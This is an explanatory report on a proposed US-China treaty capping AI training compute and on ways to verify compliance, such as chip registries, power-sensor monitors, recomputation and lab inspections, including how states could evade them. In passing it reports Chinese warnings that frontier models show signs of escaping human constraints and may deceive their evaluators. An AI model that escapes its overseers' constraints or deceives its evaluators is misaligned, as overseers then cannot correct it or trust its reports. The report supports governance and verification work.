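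### MIRI's draft agreement

A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported more than 50,000 signatories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by MIRI researchers, presents the full text of one possible agreement between states for such a ban, with commentary.

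They define superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much training would produce one, they limit the amount of training instead:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code, data and expected total; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
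| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of extra training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

These limits are low. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. In a day they perform:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²² FLOP

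The company would need the inspectors' approval for any run longer than about seven hours, and would reach the ban after:

10²⁴ ÷ (3.5 × 10²²) ≈ 29 days

At 2025 prices those chips would cost around $31 million, which is very little for a frontier developer. DeepSeek trained V3 with roughly three times the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but could not train new ones with that much compute.

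Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s running at the speed in the example would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume that a cheat would use less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed, and keep the chips busier. On either estimate, a small hidden cluster would take years to break the rule.

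Training a model of a given ability would get faster as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and would then need no approval. IFP thinks efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would shorten this to two years or less.

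The draft therefore restricts research too. It mainly targets better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips. Scientists could not publish or teach research in the banned categories, and governments could not pay for it. Scientists could still develop AI for particular jobs, such as discovering drugs. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked.

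### Who would enforce it

An Executive Council would run the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. It would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that handled daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, if Washington suspected a secret training run in China, it would complain to Beijing, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Washington could then ask the council for a challenge inspection. But the council needs consensus, so Beijing could block the inspection and any finding that it had broken the agreement. Washington would have the same veto. Baruch had tried in 1946 to stop countries from vetoing their own punishment,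 but Moscow would not accept it.

They also provide a way around it. A country with credible evidence of a dangerous project could take "Protective Actions" on its own, after trying sanctions if there was time. It could hack the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons. An American threat to bomb a Chinese data centre would be hard to believe, and very dangerous if Beijing believed it. The draft could probably restrain smaller countries much better than it could restrain the United States and China, which would run it.

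Leaving would also be difficult, because a country would have to give a year's notice and, before it left, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It is hard to imagine either government complying.

### What the two countries would lose

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies would have to abandon the larger models they are building, and the country could use its enormous stock of chips only to run existing systems and train small ones.

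China would give up its hope of catching up in AI, and also the chance to freely develop its chip industry, which it seems to value more. The ban on better AI chips would stop Huawei from closing the gap with Nvidia. Members could normally buy chips from each other, which would meet one of Beijing's complaints, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus, so Washington could keep Chinese chipmakers behind indefinitely. Beijing turned away hundreds of thousands of H200s to protect its chip industry, so it might find these limits harder to accept than the cap on training.

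Scher and colleagues also respond to critics who want to wait until the danger is clearer. They argue that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that once one exists, governments would have to police how people use it as well as how companies train its successors. This is a strong argument for acting early, but it now counts against their own draft, which allowed existing models to keep running because in August 2025 these did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models now do a good deal of AI research, so an agreement signed today would have to control that use, which Scher and colleagues warn could be much harder to monitor than training.

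Another objection is that a government with the power to track chips and question scientists could abuse it. Scher and colleagues accept this, but reply that superintelligence would be worse for freedom because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Limits on monitoring would help in the United States, but it is harder to see who would enforce them in China, where the government already uses AI rules for political control.

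Scher and colleagues also address why a pause should last for decades. A shorter one might be enough if AI systems could work out how to make their successors safe. The researchers doubt this, because the systems doing that work might themselves be unreliable. They accept that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be long enough.

Whether an agreement is worthwhile depends largely on how likely disaster is. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, and argue that no government would tolerate such a risk from a nuclear plant. But that figure summarises opinions about something that has never happened, whereas engineers can base estimates for nuclear plants on decades of experience. Someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller could reasonably find the agreement's demands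 far too great. Scher and colleagues concede in their draft that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to accept them.

Its plan for getting there is more practical. The two countries would begin with joint declarations and promises about banned uses. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year, and give notice of very large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, and the two countries agreed to it without completing the first. Advance notice of training runs would be a useful next step even for people who reject the final ban, because it would reduce surprises without preventing any of the runs.

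### Beijing's answers

The official Chinese response to pacing has been hostile to Amodei but less clear about the idea itself. The Foreign Ministry's charge of "fearmongering" responded to his September essay, which also backed chip controls on China. According to ABC News, Global Times complained that the essay was full of "containment provisions". Both replies were at least partly about containment, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a limit that applied equally to both countries.

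At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also defended every country's right to choose its own AI products and encouraged open-source technology, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Accounts of the speech mention no limit on how capable AI may become, and such a limit would be hard to combine with an open-source policy.

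In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but the party would hardly have let its own journal publish it if the leadership considered the subject foolish.

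At a forum in Hong Kong in December, several senior Chinese experts rejected the American calls for a slowdown, according to Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper citing the South China Morning Post. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, the laboratory director who co-wrote a 2021 paper on the loss of control. But he made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. The signatories of the pacing letter have a similar worry, so Gao's position leaves more room for a rule on automated research than his slogan suggests.

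Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. His concern has some merit because, as Roytburg notes, a few rich companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would find it easiest to comply with extensive testing and verification. Gong nonetheless wanted mandatory incident reporting, as in aviation, and urged the two governments to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which ones they must report. Bengio had asked for much the same in New York.

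Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This is a problem for if-then rules, which work only if someone detects the triggering condition in time. A cap on training compute is cruder but has an advantage here, because a developer can calculate the total before training starts.

Gao and Xue both advise the government, but neither was speaking for it. Cui Tiankai, the former ambassador, was also speaking unofficially when he told a defence conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI.

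### The White House position

The Trump administration opposes any world body with power over AI. In early September it urged the other G20 countries to avoid new AI rules, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). Three weeks later Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports.

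Kratsios gave the reasons at the Security Council the next day. He said that rapid progress was no reason to press pause, and that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). His point about understanding is a fair argument against fixing a permanent FLOP limit now, but it also supports common tests and incident reports, since governments learn about the technology from both.

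The administration has left some room for cooperation. In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said Washington saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues and was discussing responses to certain security threats with its allies (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026)). By November Bessent was ready to exchange testing methods with China as well. Neither he nor Trump has endorsed a limit on automated research or a cap on training.

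## How each side could check the other's compliance, 2023–2026

A cap on AI training would mean little if neither government could tell whether the other was keeping to it. The 2015 promise on hacking included no way to check compliance, and the game of racing and restraint suggests that good detection could make up for a lack of trust. Whether anyone could detect AI violations reliably enough is both an engineering and a political question, and most of the detailed work on it dates from 2025 and 2026.

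### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that a country's declared computers are doing what it says they are doing and checking that it has no undeclared ones. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq could do only the first, and they missed the weapons programme in neighbouring buildings. An inspector who could do only the second would know where every chip was, but not whether any were being used to train a banned model.

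Both questions are about chips because an AI developer's other main ingredients, data and algorithms, take up no space and leave nothing to photograph.

### Satellites and electricity records

A large data centre is hard to hide because it gives off so much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). It draws about 10 megawatts day and night and must shed the same amount of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The computers would fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower but only 3 per cent of other commercial buildings do, so a row of towers beside a fairly small building looks unusual from above. In one test, a satellite-image classifier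 found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. Electricity records stop being useful at about the same size. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to examine one by one. Roughly 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is ordinary for a business.

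Governments can use satellites now, without anyone's permission, and the images reveal little that rivals do not already photograph. Electricity records require the other country's cooperation and could reveal how much power its military sites use. Neither method shows what a data centre is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 10,000-chip limit comes from a single study of public images, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the limit holds only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

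### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors could instead start where the chips are made. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they use, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would need access to a few dozen plants at most to record each new chip and follow it through packaging and testing to the data centre that installs it. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work even under a strict agreement, because it tracks chips one at a time. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

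The registry would expose sales figures and customers, including armed forces. Companies already keep many of the necessary records, so work could start soon, but the records for existing chips have large gaps. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research could trace many of these but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

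A registry would be particularly difficult for China. A complete Chinese declaration would have to include smuggled Nvidia chips, so their owners would be admitting that they broke American export rules, and Washington would probably have to promise not to punish them. Congress wants trackable chips to enforce those same rules, so Beijing could reasonably ask whether the registry was meant to serve the agreement or the export controls. In return, the United States would need access to Huawei's suppliers, since TSMC's records would not cover the chips China makes for itself.

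### If 2 per cent of the chips are missing

Suppose that a country has a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them. That would be a better record than anyone has today, but 20,000 chips would still be missing. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice, as in the example for MIRI's draft agreement, together they perform:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

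The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The missing chips could reach that total in:

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 125,000 seconds ≈ 35 hours

Koopmanschap and Barten list the compute caps in four proposals, from MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷. The time that the same 20,000 chips would take to reach the cap varies widely across this range, and the number of chips that inspectors could safely lose track of varies just as much.

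| Cap (FLOP) | Time for 20,000 missing chips to reach it | Missing chips that would need a year to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 35 hours | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | 14 days | 800 |
| 10²⁶ | 5 months | 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 4 years | 80,000 |

Inspectors would have to find all but about 80 of the million chips (0.008 per cent) to make a secret run take at least a year to reach the lowest cap, 10²⁴ FLOP. For the highest cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, they could lose track of about 80,000 (8 per cent). Satellites would also help with the highest cap, because a site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest they can reliably find, would need nearly eight years to reach it. The same site would reach the lowest cap in less than three days.

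The missing chips might be spread across many sites, which used to make them much less useful for training. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, advises negotiators to assume that developers will be able to train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. The table is based on the same assumption.

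A high cap is therefore much easier to check, but it allows far more capable models and becomes looser every year as algorithms improve. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the rate IFP thinks possible, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today will need only 10²⁴ in three years. To keep banning that model, negotiators would have to lower the cap a thousandfold, from a level that inspectors could probably enforce to one that they could not. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first enforcement method to stop working as the cap falls. Inspectors can monitor known chips under any cap and, as a last resort, switch them off.

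### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors who visit a data centre need no new technology to count the chips, compare them with the registry and see how the operator has connected them, but they cannot tell by looking what the chips are computing. The host would have to reveal the location and layout of a valuable site and would worry about what a visitor might leave behind. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment so that any future inspections will be less alarming.

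One way to check a training run is to repeat parts of it, as Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The developer keeps the code, the data and copies of the model from different stages of training. A checker picks a few stages at random, reruns the training from one saved copy with the same code and data, and sees whether the result matches the next copy. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for customers who pay a company to train a model. The company records a *hash* for each block of work, a short string of characters that is calculated from the data, changes if the data change, and cannot be used to recover them. The customer reruns selected blocks in a protected part of a computer and compares the results, allowing for small differences in how chips round numbers. Each block can be checked separately, so several machines can share the job.

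Recomputation provides strong evidence that the declared work took place, but it requires sharing the most secrets, since the checker's computer needs the actual code, data and weights. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two countries would build, secure and monitor together. Each would send its secrets there, the computers would run the agreed tests, and the other country would learn only the results. Nobody has built one for this purpose, and neither government is likely to send its best model to a facility its rival helped design until experts have spent a long time trying to breach its security.

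Recomputation alone also cannot show that the chips did no undeclared work. To check for that, Baker and colleagues suggest adding up the declared work and comparing the total with what the chips could have done, using measurements such as power consumption.

Companies have begun piloting ways to verify compliance. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's trial of recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers, and a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Amodo has a commercial interest in optimism about the field, and its August 2026 account describes work still in progress and reports no results.

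### Sensors, chips and network cables

Power sensors have produced better measurements. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Their software could tell training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways and tested a detector on each disguise when it had seen only the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 per cent under the fourth, which an extra rule raised to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also made training 28 to 69 per cent slower.

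In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) described a monitor that first learned what permitted work looked like on a particular chip, then flagged anything else. In a test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If the first recording of permitted work is incomplete or dishonest, the monitor may fail, in some cases without any sign that it has.

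These results are impressive for a single chip, but Kimpson's test model was tiny by current standards. The one false alarm is not enough to establish a rate, but if it were typical, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need software that looked for patterns across many chips, and nobody has shown that such software works at that scale. The sensors would be cheap to fit compared with replacing chips, though someone would have to guard them. Other researchers have used similar signals to recover parts of a model's design, even though the sensors do not read code or data directly, so the host country would want a say in who kept the recordings.

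The chips could also report their own activity. Some already have security features that can confirm which program is running without showing it to outsiders, and Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the clearest view of what a chip is doing. But the United States would have to trust reports from Huawei's chips, and China would have to trust reports from Nvidia's. Harack and colleagues note that engineers cannot examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

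*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a network device that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The device calculates hashes of all the data going in and out and gives the other country only the hashes. An auditor can later pick some of the hashes and ask for the original data, which the operator sends to a secure facility for checking. Both countries watch the device through splitters on the optical fibre, so neither has to trust a processor that the other built.

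The auditor does not need to check everything. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record with a probability of:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

Nuclear inspectors use the same arithmetic to check cans of plutonium, and the number of checks does not grow with the size of the data centre.

So far the device exists only as a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point to existing network equipment that has reached that speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. A more serious limit is that the design does not prevent secret work. It only makes the results harder to take out of the building, and in the worst case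 Cankaya and colleagues consider, enough data to copy a large model could still leave unnoticed in under three days.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People working on a secret project may reveal it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests something similar for AI, with asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers and look for inconsistencies, much as chemical weapons inspectors are allowed to interview staff at the plants they visit. Intelligence agencies would continue to intercept messages and recruit informants whatever the agreement allowed.

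These methods can reveal intentions and hidden sites, which sensors on declared chips cannot. They require little preparation, and a well-run whistleblower programme could reveal violations without exposing trade secrets. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

How much a whistleblower programme would reveal also depends on the country. An American engineer with evidence of a secret project could go to a newspaper or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a state project could expect an espionage charge. Beijing would therefore probably learn more from such a programme than Washington would, and American negotiators would have good reason to want technical checks as well.

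### Two studies from July 2025

Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by whether governments could verify them immediately and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
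| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They think the work on data centres might take only a few years. External devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused effort, while new features inside chips would take several years to design, make and install widely. Their optimism carries some weight because they deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including scattered training, rapidly improving algorithms and an agreement that covered secret government work.

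The low rating for weapons matters after Shenzhen because the understanding Bessent described, about keeping humans involved in military decisions, belongs to the category that is hardest to check. Inspectors can visit a data centre, which stays in one place, but no armed force wants a rival to examine the software in its drones.

Baker and colleagues recommend six kinds of check: security features on chips, network devices, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They believe that a full version of any one of these could eventually verify an agreement by itself, and that several together would cover for one another's failures. If three independent methods each had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would catch it is:

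1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 per cent

In the game of racing and restraint, that would be enough for a country to hold back even if it thought its rival only about 25 per cent likely to comply. Mediocre methods could therefore be good enough in combination. But this works only if the methods fail for different reasons, and a secret data centre would evade every device on declared chips.

The two studies agree on most of the engineering but differ on how much to rely on technical checks. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but warn that a determined country could probably evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Checks that rely on people could provide some assurance much sooner. Harack and colleagues expect technical checks to provide most of the verification, because they consider human sources too unreliable, and too great a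 security risk, to support an agreement alone.

### Small experiments and automated researchers

A cap on training leaves developers free to look for better algorithms, so MIRI's draft also restricts research. Scher, who works at MIRI, examined 28 ways to check such restrictions. The main difficulty is that research can need little equipment. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that used less computing power than eight H100 chips, roughly one server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

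A secret team could invent a better algorithm, but it would have trouble testing or using it at scale without showing it to an inspector. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so developers need big clusters to find out which are worth using. Inspectors could require every training run on a monitored cluster to use methods that were already known or had nothing to do with frontier AI.

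Scher thinks that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier of AI research, which is few enough to monitor. Making the research illegal might cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, although Scher calls this guess speculative. Both points become weaker as AI systems take over research, because inspectors cannot interview a copied model or track where it is used, and a secret project that no longer needs many experts has fewer people who might report it.

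Scher judges that whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work are ready to use, but that most checks on how chips are used still need a lot of development. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could use verification powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. This is a real concern because the system would monitor scientists' computers, and a treaty could do little to prevent such abuse inside China.

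### Inspectors now, or engineers first

Choussat and Khoja (2026), of CAIS, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments need no new technology to check each other's compliance. Under their proposal, "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's frontier AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and experiment logs, but they could not change anything. Most AI companies already record much of this for their own use, so giving inspectors access could be fairly simple. AI systems would help the inspectors read the records.

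The proposal's great strength is that human inspectors can enforce rules that sensors cannot. A power probe may be able to tell training from inference, but it can't tell an AI agent doing forbidden research from one fixing a company's payroll software, because both are running inference. An inspector who reads the logs can tell them apart, look into the jobs that use the most computing power, and check how long agents work without supervision. Inspection looks like the most practical method in the short term for enforcing a limit on automated research, the subject of the employees' letter.

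The drawback is that each country would see nearly all of the other's methods. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs and companies cannot keep out determined foreign spies. This is partly right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If everything worth knowing were already easy to steal, Chinese companies would have little need for the distillation campaigns that American agencies accuse them of. American companies are also ahead, so they would give away more than they learned.

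Choussat and Khoja compare their inspectors with the Americans and Soviets who counted each other's missiles. But the missile inspections kept warhead designs secret, while inspecting a whole lab would reveal the AI equivalent of those designs. Governments would accept that only if they feared disaster more than they did in the 1980s, or if the secrets were less valuable.

The proposed way to find hidden projects is to audit the chipmakers and then check satellite images and electricity use. This could work tolerably well with a high cap or a rule aimed at the largest companies, but with a cap as low as MIRI's, the 80 missing chips would be enough to defeat it.

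Others expect a much longer wait. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as chips that measure their own use, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that these chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centres. If work began now, they would be in place sometime between 2032 and 2034. By then, chip production may be spread among more companies and harder to monitor. Ansari does not think the equipment has to be tamper-proof, because it might be enough for inspectors to see when someone has tampered with it, as with nuclear seals.

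Fist, Khan and colleagues take a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They wrote the Institute for Progress's proposals for pacing AI development, and they want the US government to speed up work on verification now because their own plan would be impossible to carry out without preparation. They are not sure that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its drawbacks, but verification technology would give later governments the choice.

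The disagreement over readiness is largely about secrecy. If both governments were frightened enough to open their laboratories, inspectors could start within months and would probably catch most large violations at the companies they visited. But in 2026 both plainly insist on keeping their models and methods secret, so they need devices that nobody has tested in a working data centre against a determined state. The "years of engineering" view is therefore the better guide to what Washington and Beijing could sign today, even if Choussat and Khoja are right about what is physically possible.

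Neither country has yet given outsiders this kind of access even at home. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service. But no rule lets an independent evaluator stay inside a laboratory while a model is being developed. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists self-improvement and models that deceive their evaluators as risks and recommends safety checks during training, but it is still guidance. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators for American companies, but the proposal is not law. If either government placed inspectors in its own laboratories, it would learn what such access involves before asking the other to accept it.

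Scientists from the two countries have begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western authors and published five days after the Shenzhen summit, discusses how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that someone can check, and how to develop the tools in a way that both countries would trust. There is a good precedent for doing this before a treaty exists. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their instruments agreed. An AI version could be much cheaper. The two teams could put power sensors on a single rack of older chips, train an open-weight model that anyone can download, and compare readings without exposing either country's secrets.
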